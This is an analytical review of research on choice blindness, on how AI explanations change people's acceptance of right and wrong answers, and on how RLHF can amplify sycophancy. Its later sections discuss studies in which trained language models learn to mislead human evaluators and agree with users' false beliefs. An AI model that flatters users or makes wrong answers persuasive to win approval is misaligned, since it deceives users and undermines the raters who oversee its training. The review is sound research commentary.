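In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues present choice blindness as a way to continue the work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known example, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left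 by almost four to one, but explained their choices by qualities such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often answer such questions with a theory. The shopper knows that good stockings have a fine knit, so she infers that the knit impressed her. A stranger could have made the same inference, so one way to test whether people can observe the causes of their own judgements is to check whether their reports are more accurate than a stranger's guesses.

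Nisbett and Bellows (1977) asked students to judge a job applicant from a file. The researchers varied details such as her looks and academic record, then asked the students how much each detail had affected their judgements. Other students, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgements. The two groups gave very similar answers, but their answers did not match the real effects well, except for judgements of the applicant's intelligence.

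A theory about oneself can still be correct. Someone who says she ate because she was hungry is probably right, even if she worked it out the way a friend would have. Her report is reliable to the extent that the theory fits the case, and her confidence is little evidence that it does.

### Asking for something people never noticed

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected to Nisbett and Wilson's method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report what they are attending to and can remember it for a short while afterwards. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 aloud can accurately report the intermediate results as she reaches them. But if a researcher later asks her why she did something, and she never attended to the reason, she can only infer it. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson had often asked for information that people never had, so their results don't show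 that people are bad at reporting their thoughts.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller added in 1978 that some causes show up only when researchers compare groups. A shopper who handles four pairs of stockings once cannot tell that people in general favour the right-hand pair. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also questioned whether position was the right thing to ask about. If shoppers inspected the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the last, "this one seemed better" could be a true report of the thought that decided their choice, even though the order had influenced that thought.

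A narrower claim survives these objections. People can often say what went through their minds, but they have no special knowledge of causes that never did. Choice blindness experiments partly avoid this problem, because the participant had certainly paid attention to the chosen face a few seconds earlier. They can also show that a particular person's explanation is wrong. Any one shopper might have preferred the right-hand stockings wherever they lay, but a participant who chose a blonde woman cannot have chosen her for her dark hair.

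### Swaps that people notice but don't report

The detection rates are accurate only if people who notice a swap say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer then showed them the rejected photograph for five seconds before asking them to explain their choice.

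Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They identified 84% of the swapped pairs, including 115 of 135 that they had not reported, and wrongly picked about 3% of the others. Their pupils had also widened more at unreported swaps than at photographs they had chosen.

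Ten participants never reported a swap during the task, though all later said they had noticed some. Nine of the ten had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the pictures in front of them. If so, they were cooperating with an odd request rather than confabulating, because confabulators believe what they say. Pennycook's participants may have done something similar when asked how profound a random sentence was.

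Grassi and colleagues' evidence for such hidden detection, which they call conclusive, is strong for their own experiment but cannot show how many of Johansson's participants noticed the swap. Grassi's team used more swaps and no sleight of hand, and gave people five seconds to look before they had to speak. Some people who identified swaps later may also not have noticed them at the time. Someone who learns about the swaps can look at a pair, remember which picture she explained, and realise that she prefers the other. Pupil measurements avoid this problem, but pupils can widen without the person knowing what was wrong.

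On the other hand, Johansson's team probably missed some detections. It let participants pick out swapped faces only after they said they had noticed something, so it never tested the memory of those who said no. The 13% figure is best read as the share of swaps that people reported, which is probably lower than the share they noticed.

Hidden detection explains the political results less easily, since a person who was only playing along has little reason to move towards the false answer a week later. But that shift does not rule it out. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment by Janis and King in which people who knowingly argued for an assigned position moved towards it. Some of the Swedish participants could have noticed the change, defended the answer to avoid awkwardness, and partly persuaded themselves.

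### Reasoning as a way of persuading others

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. In later work, they gave equal weight to justifying oneself. Inventing a case for whatever answer one seems to have given looks like a serious defect if the purpose of reasoning is to find the truth, but less so if the purpose is to persuade others and justify oneself.

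On this theory, people should be one-sided when they produce arguments, because a speaker gains little by making her opponent's case. They can also be lazy, because offering the first decent reason and improving it if somebody objects takes less effort than anticipating every objection alone. But people should be more demanding when they evaluate arguments from others, who may be mistaken or trying to mislead them.

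The theory therefore predicts that people will reason better when they can argue with each other. Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle that required choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of the students working alone, 9% found the answer, compared with 75% of groups. Groups would have done much worse if they had succeeded only when one member could have solved the puzzle alone. The result supports the claim about how people reason, but not necessarily the claim about evolution, since people could also learn through years of conversation to be lazy about their own arguments and strict about other people's.

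### Rejecting one's own argument

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016) used choice blindness to test the difference directly. Participants solved short problems and gave a reason for each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other fruit, none of the apples are organic, and participants had to say what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of it is not organic. Participants then saw other people's answers and arguments and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as another person's, and attributed a different answer to the participant.

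Some people realised that the argument presented as someone else's was their own. Of those who didn't, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected it. They rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so thinking that the arguments were someone else's made them better at telling the two apart, not just more critical.

A stranger's name alone may not explain the percentages. Some people would probably have rejected their argument on a second reading even under their own name. Those who missed the trick may also have cared least about their original answer. And because the researchers had credited them with a different answer, they may have rejected the argument partly to defend that one. But defending an answer they never gave would not by itself make people better at telling good arguments from bad, so the difference in how often they rejected each is more informative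 than the percentages themselves.

### Is a chatbot a stranger?

A chatbot's reply starts out as somebody else's argument, which should encourage scrutiny, but a person who asks about an unfamiliar subject usually has no rival answer to compare it with. Trouche's participants had one, because they believed that they had already given a different answer. Mercier and Sperber also expect people to be strict mainly with conclusions they dislike. If a user asks why her plan is a good one and gets back five reasons, she may be about as lenient with them as with her own arguments, because they support her view.

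Users can also come to treat a chatbot's reply as their own. In the State Farm case, the K&L Gates lawyers had to stand behind citations from another firm's outline. The special master, however, read them as someone else's argument and looked them up out of interest. A user who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a report and later has to justify it to a colleague is in a similar position to the lawyers. Unlike Strandberg's participants, this user may remember where the answer came from, but still has a reason to defend it.

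People can even lose track of which reply they preferred. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers, and they failed to report 91% of the cases in which their choice was swapped for the other answer. None of these experiments tested whether people who adopt a chatbot's argument become less critical of it. A version of Trouche's experiment could test this by having some people only read a chatbot's argument and others submit it as their own answer. Everyone would then judge the same argument under a stranger's name and under their own. The experiment would need both good and bad arguments to show whether people had become more lenient overall or worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

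## What happens when a machine supplies the answer and the reasons

A chatbot usually gives an answer and reasons for it in the same reply. The person who asked only has to decide whether to accept the answer. She doesn't have to think up reasons for it, as the students did for the daring firefighter, and nobody has tricked her into believing it is her own. Several recent experiments put people in this position with a mix of right and wrong answers, so their results can show whether the machine's reasons helped people tell the two apart or only made them more willing to agree.

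### Arguments about common sense

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that people can answer without help, such as where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The questions came from two collections that developers use to test language models, and the researchers kept the official right answer and one wrong answer to each. For every answer, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote one rationale arguing that it was plausible and another arguing that it was not. Its case for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and its case against was that people often share them.

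Raters read one rationale or both, then scored the answers from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), which produced 3,000 ratings. For comparison, the researchers used ratings from an earlier study in which raters saw the same answers without rationales. The table averages the two collections.

| Rationale shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
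| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by about 0.46 points, and arguments against them lowered their ratings by about as much. The rationales added no evidence about the situation and only mentioned circumstances that might hold, such as a shared bedroom. A rater may have overlooked such a circumstance, but the model could argue either side of any answer on request, so the existence of an argument was very little evidence of whether the answer was right.

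Ratings from people who read only the case for a wrong answer differed by almost a full point from ratings by people who read only the case against it. This is the safest comparison because it does not rely on the earlier study.

People rated right answers about 0.35 points lower when a rationale supported them. Palta and colleagues suggest this is because people expect speakers not to say too much, as Grice argued, so a speaker who argues for something obvious seems to think it is in doubt. The 17 language models that rated the same answers instead gave right answers higher ratings when a rationale supported them.

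Supporting rationales raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of right answers, so the overall average changed by at most 0.1 points in either collection. Reporting only the average would have made the rationales look harmless. But the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank by more than 40%, so the raters probably became worse at telling them apart, not just more generous. This gap is not quite d′, which also depends on how widely the ratings spread. In one of the two collections, the change with supporting rationales was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The researchers also chose GPT-4o because a small panel found its rationales the most convincing, so rationales from other models might sway people less.

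### Exam answers that readers can't check

To find readers who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer, Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates. They showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

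One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answers with either R1's reasoning trace (the working text it generates before it answers), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. A second model wrote the explanations afterwards. For the one-sided explanations, the researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The last two columns show d′ and c, calculated from the published acceptance rates.

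| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues also published recall and accuracy figures that imply slightly different rates. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.19 for the answer alone, 0.46 for the one-sided explanation, 0.54 for the two-sided one and 0.58 for the trace, so the pattern is the same.

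In their abstract, the researchers call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". They were persuasive, since c fell by about 0.2, which means people leaned further toward acceptance. But d′ also rose, which means people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted about 14 points more of the right answers and 4 points more of the wrong ones. If the explanation had only made them more lenient, the same rise for right answers would have meant accepting about 69% of the wrong answers, but they accepted 58%.

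Palod and colleagues also write that one-sided explanations and traces significantly increased "false trust" compared with the answer alone. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and in their figures it was highest with the answer alone (47.3%), followed by one-sided explanations (43.9%) and traces (41.9%).

We also can't conclude that traces help. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18. The largest difference from the answer alone was 0.42, for the trace, which is only about 1.6 times the standard error of that difference.

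The researchers' statistical tests do not settle the matter, because they never compare a trace or a one-sided explanation with the answer alone. They compare every other format only with the two-sided explanation. People who saw only the answer were less accurate than the two-sided group (p = 0.032), and people who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than the two-sided group (p = 0.017). Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the 15 comparisons made. The trace did not differ significantly from the two-sided explanation on either measure. In a simpler calculation in the same paper, the two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

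### Explanations that feel helpful

Participants said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI got its answer, compared with 57% of the traces, but they judged answers no more accurately with the explanations than with the traces. This result fits the distinction Sun (2026) makes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* between how plausible an explanation seems to people and its utility, meaning whether it helps them achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions.

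The published percentages imply that participants found 62 of the 100 traces behind right answers helpful, and 51 of the 100 behind wrong ones. An unhelpful trace was therefore a slight warning that the answer was wrong, much as failing to find an explanation for a claim can be. But people relied on this sign far more than was justified, accepting 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and only 36% of the others.

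Two-sided explanations may have given readers a different clue. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who cannot do the integral may still notice that it identifies no actual mistake. This is a guess about why the format might help, and the experiment did not test it.

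### A chatbot that is secretly wrong half the time

Palod's participants saw an AI answer to every problem, but most people choose when to ask a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people that choice in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven problems from an expanded Cognitive Reflection Test, the test known for its bat-and-ball problem. Most of them could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short rationale each time.

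In Study 1, 121 people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Another 238 people had one and consulted it on just over half of the problems. They solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, for example by using a calculator.

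Accounts of the research give both 80% and 73% as the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and both figures are in the preprint. In Study 1, people followed the chatbot on 79.8% of the problems where they consulted it and it was wrong. Across all the studies, the figure was 73.2%. In the remaining cases across the studies, people rejected the wrong answer and either solved the problem (19.7%) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

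Both figures exclude problems on which people never consulted the chatbot. With those included, people in Study 1 consulted the chatbot and followed it on about 42% of the problems for which it had a wrong answer.

Even the lower figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of themselves. Someone who thinks "ten cents", asks the chatbot and reads "ten cents" counts as having followed it. We can estimate how often it misled people by assuming that it had no effect on problems where they did not consult it. This is reasonable, since people in Study 2 who rarely or never used it did about as well as they would have without access. The 14.3-point fall in accuracy must then come entirely from the 52.8% of problems on which people consulted it, where accuracy would have fallen by about 27 points. So out of every 100 times that people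 consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times, but it turned a right answer into a wrong one only about 27 times, which is still a large effect.

By the same reasoning, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points when people consulted it.

The results also don't show how carefully people scrutinized the answers. Shaw and Nave always count following a wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the problem as offloading. A person who checks the chatbot's reasoning carefully but misses the mistake would therefore count as having surrendered. The count also covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out anyone who copies a right answer without reading the rationale. To measure scrutiny, the researchers would need something like reading times, or work that people wrote down before opening the chat.

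People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers, was only about 5 points higher, so the difference in confidence was about twice the difference in accuracy. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

### Rewards, feedback and time pressure

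In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. In Study 3, they gave some participants 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every problem whether they had got it right. We can again calculate d′ and c from how often people followed the chatbot's right and wrong answers on the problems where they consulted it.

| Study and condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | d′ | c |
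|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot available | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Rewards and feedback together made people much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right ones. If they had simply become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more of both. But they still followed it more than half the time when it was wrong.

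The experiment does not show whether money or feedback made the difference, because participants received both or neither. The effect was not specific to AI, since accuracy also rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on one problem that everyone had to solve without the chatbot. People seem to have worked harder on the problems and then noticed when their own solution disagreed with the chatbot's. This would not help someone who can't solve the problem, like most of Palod's participants.

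With only 30 seconds, people followed wrong answers about as often as right ones. The difference from the group without a time limit could be due to chance (p = 0.102), and some people probably ran out of time before they could enter a right answer. The result is at best a hint that hurried people don't tell good advice from bad.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. But across the three studies, their accuracy depended more on whether the chatbot was right, so trust also helped them when it was. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoy thinking, depended on the chatbot less.

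### When explanations help people catch errors

The clearest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, in which 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 20 saw only its answers, and the other groups also saw either its explanations, explanations by human experts, or the probability it gave to each option.

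| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Corrected" here means that a person rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. People could also reject it and choose another wrong option, so the published rates give only a bound on d′, not its exact value. People who saw the model's explanations accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers, so their d′ was at least 1.17. To match this, the answer-only group would have had to accept fewer than 20% of the wrong answers while accepting 62.5% of the right ones, which seems unlikely given how few errors they corrected. The explanations therefore almost certainly helped people in this sample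 tell right answers from wrong ones.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. The researchers also report the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, so one may be a mistake. The difference in accuracy is still large enough to be fairly convincing.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

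In another experiment with 100 people, those who saw written explanations from a model corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. These differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the two groups saw answers from different AI systems.

The material may explain the contrast. A law school question gives readers everything they need in words, so they can compare each step of an explanation with the passage. If an explanation treats "some" as "all", they can see the error by rereading the sentence. Matching a verbal description to a grid of shapes is harder. The exam problems in Palod's experiment were in words and symbols, but most readers didn't know enough to check the steps. An explanation may therefore help people find errors when it gives them something they can check, but these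 experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

Earlier research that Palod and colleagues review is consistent with this idea. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers can check an answer against a source, and an inconsistency shows them that at least one statement is false.

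Other changes seem to affect how much people trust a model more than how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate a language model is when they read its default explanations. Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to discourage over-reliance on a model, and found that they reduced it but did not make people's reliance more appropriate overall. Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported that confidence scores brought people's trust in an older kind of AI system closer to its real accuracy, but did not improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that had the same score.

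### When deferring is reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of their research, likewise says that deferring to AI can be rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

Suppose a reader judges answers as well as the people who saw one-sided explanations in Palod's experiment, finding 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones convincing. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an answer is right, given whether the explanation convinced her.

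| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an answer is right if it convinces her | 56% | 96% |
| Probability that it is right if it doesn't | 38% | 92% |
| Her accuracy if she goes by her impression | 58% | 72% |
| Her accuracy if she accepts everything | 50% | 95% |

If the AI is right half the time, she should use her judgement, even though it is poor. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she would do much better to ignore her judgement. When she doubts an answer from the more accurate AI, the answer still has a 92% chance of being right. She would need to be very good at spotting errors before her doubts deserved more weight than the AI's record.

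The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often are not. Let P be the probability that an answer is right, G what she gains by accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and L what she loses by accepting a wrong one. She should accept the answer if:

P × G > (1 − P) × L

At P = 0.5, this holds only if L is smaller than G, but at P = 0.95 it holds unless L is more than 19 times as large as G. Accepting the AI's film suggestion is sensible, because she loses only an evening if she doesn't enjoy it. If the AI suggests a drug dose, a wrong answer could easily do her more than 19 times as much harm as spending a few minutes looking for another source.

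By this standard, people sometimes defer too little. In the law school experiment, participants who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, although they would have scored 60% by copying every one. Shaw and Nave's participants, who had no reason to suspect the chatbot had been tampered with, also lost less accuracy than the word "surrender" suggests. In Study 1, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people without one. With rewards and feedback, however, people did about equally well with the chatbot (63.3%) and without it (64.2%).

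Deferring to AI may also weaken people's skills over time. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who regularly used AI to look for disease with an endoscope appeared to get worse at doing it without AI. If this happens more widely, a person who reasonably defers today may be less able to notice when the AI is wrong next year.

P is the hardest quantity to estimate in practice. An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be right nearly always on common questions but only half the time on obscure ones, and its explanations can sound equally good on both. A user needs a record of how often it is right on the kind of question she is asking, but she seldom has one.

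Small error rates also add up when a document contains many claims. The State Farm brief had 27 citations. If each had a 95% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 27 were right would be only about 25%. A lawyer who filed such a brief unchecked would probably submit at least one wrong citation, even though any given citation was probably right. Searching a legal database for each case would take little effort compared with the harm of a court sanction.

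## What happens when human approval trains the machine

AI developers train language models on people's ratings of answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater who accepts an invented citation can therefore affect what a model writes for everyone, whereas a lawyer who accepts one affects a single case.

### From paired choices to a score

Raters read a prompt and two answers to it, and pick the better answer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices:

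P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

Suppose an untrained reward model scores the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The formula gives the rater's choice a 38% probability. Training measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 0.97, and adjusts the reward model to reduce it, raising the first score and lowering the second. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. The formula has no term for truth, so the scores reflect whatever made people choose one answer over another.

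### From scores to new answers

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the language model itself. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

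Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result of this training in the ideal case. The new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(βr)

β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that before training, a model corrects a user's false belief 80% of the time and agrees with it 20%, and that agreeing scores one point higher. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time if β is 1 and 65% if β is 2. If agreeing scored one point lower, the same training would make the model agree less often.

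Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the original model's answers, where r is an answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. When β is small, comparing the average scores of answers with and without the behaviour is enough to predict whether it will become more common. When β is large, a few very high-scoring answers that agree with the user can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

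### Swapping raters' choices

All this assumes that the recorded choices reflect what people prefer. Wu tested this assumption in the experiment modelled on the swapped photographs. Each of the 50 online workers compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page, where the original pair was no longer visible. On four trials, this page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The workers failed to report 91% of these swaps.

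There were 200 swaps in total, and 39 of the 50 workers reported none of theirs. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the worker saw the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information". Wu used language models to classify what each explanation referred to, then checked the results by hand.

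| What the explanation referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer shown after the swap | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong answer. More fitted the original choice, so some workers may have explained their choice from memory without reading the page closely, or noticed the swap and said nothing.

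Wu argues that this distinction doesn't matter for training, because a worker who notices a swap and stays silent produces the same corrupted data as one who doesn't notice. But the swaps happened after the workers had made their real choices. In ordinary rating work, the developer would have recorded those choices, and nothing on a later page would have changed them. The experiment shows that stated reasons are a poor check on what a rater chose, but not that 91%, or any other share, of preference labels are wrong.

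Wu reports some evidence of how reliable the labels are, though asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would be a more direct test. The workers agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Researchers and raters had agreed on 63% of pairs when the dataset was first made. Wu infers from the 63% figure that 10–15% of the labels are wrong. However, if every pair has a right answer and two judges are independent and equally accurate, 63% agreement means that each is wrong about a quarter of the time. Some disagreement must also come from real differences in taste, which are not errors.

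Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined whether individual raters were consistent. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The verdicts therefore depend a good deal on whose ratings developers keep, although the 18.6% is not an error rate, because removing any group of raters can overturn close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to be more reliable when one answer is clearly better than when they must judge values or unfamiliar questions.

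### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped some of the labels in 160,800 pairs from a public dataset, so that the rejected answer counted as the chosen one, and trained reward models on these pairs. Wu then measured the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers in 8,552 other pairs. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and flipping about 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen answer higher, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

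Some of this follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, though Wu presents it as damage that the standard test fails to catch. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points. If 16.3% of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins only 77% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap that fits those data is 1.2 points. The reward model should become less certain, but it should still rank A first.

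With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model did rank 11% of pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, and with 30% flipped, 20%. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels had been flipped, the less these choices improved on random selection, at least when scored by the model trained on the original labels. With half flipped, the labels carry no information, and the choices were, as expected, no better than random.

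The highest score from the flawed reward models still rose as the number of candidate answers grew. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A rising score is therefore no evidence that the answers are getting better.

Flipping labels only on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. This particularly worries Wu because people may be least reliable on close calls. But the test flipped all the labels in each group, and an unsure rater who guesses will reverse only about half of the close ones, so the test probably exaggerates the harm.

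Wu's study is a single-author preprint with a small sample of raters and reward models much smaller than those developers commonly use. It also tested whether language models could replace the raters, and the results suggest that this would remove some errors and introduce others. When Wu told 15 models, wrongly, that they had preferred the other answer, nine nearly always corrected the mistake. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and urged them to reconsider, a typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

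### When raters share a weakness

Raters' random mistakes make a reward model less certain but do not favour any particular kind of answer. Mistakes are a bigger problem for training when raters tend to make the same ones.

A model writes 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 40 are plainly wrong and 10 are persuasively wrong. Raters approve 90% of the right answers, 30% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the persuasively wrong ones. They approve 45 right answers, 12 plain errors and 9 persuasive errors. The share of right answers rises from 50% to 68%, but the share of errors that are persuasive also rises, from 20% to 43% (9 of 21). The last column of the table shows the result of a second round, in which the same kind of raters judge the approved answers and the developer again keeps only those they approve.

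| | All answers | Approved once | Approved twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 50% | 68% | 78% |
| Share of errors that are persuasive | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| Share of errors that raters would accept | 42% | 56% | 72% |

The raters judge the same way throughout and would accept 90% of the right answers every time. But their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) falls from 1.48 on the original answers to 1.14 on those approved once, because the selection removes easy errors. If the selection continued indefinitely, 83% of the answers would be right and every remaining error would be persuasive. The raters would then accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, so their d′ would be zero.

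Users are still better off in this example. Someone who judges answers as the raters do would accept 21 wrong answers out of every 100 from the original model, but only about 18 out of every 100 from the approved set. But their judgement becomes less useful for finding the errors that remain. Real training could have worse results, because it can teach a model to write persuasive errors more often, not just filter the answers it already gives.

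### Testing trained models on people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a language model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about these passages, and the other used a reward model based on general preferences from users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI answers. They had too few human ratings of the programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This stood in for human evaluators, who had mostly relied on a few simple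 tests of their own in a pilot study.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people with experience with reading tasks had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
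|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
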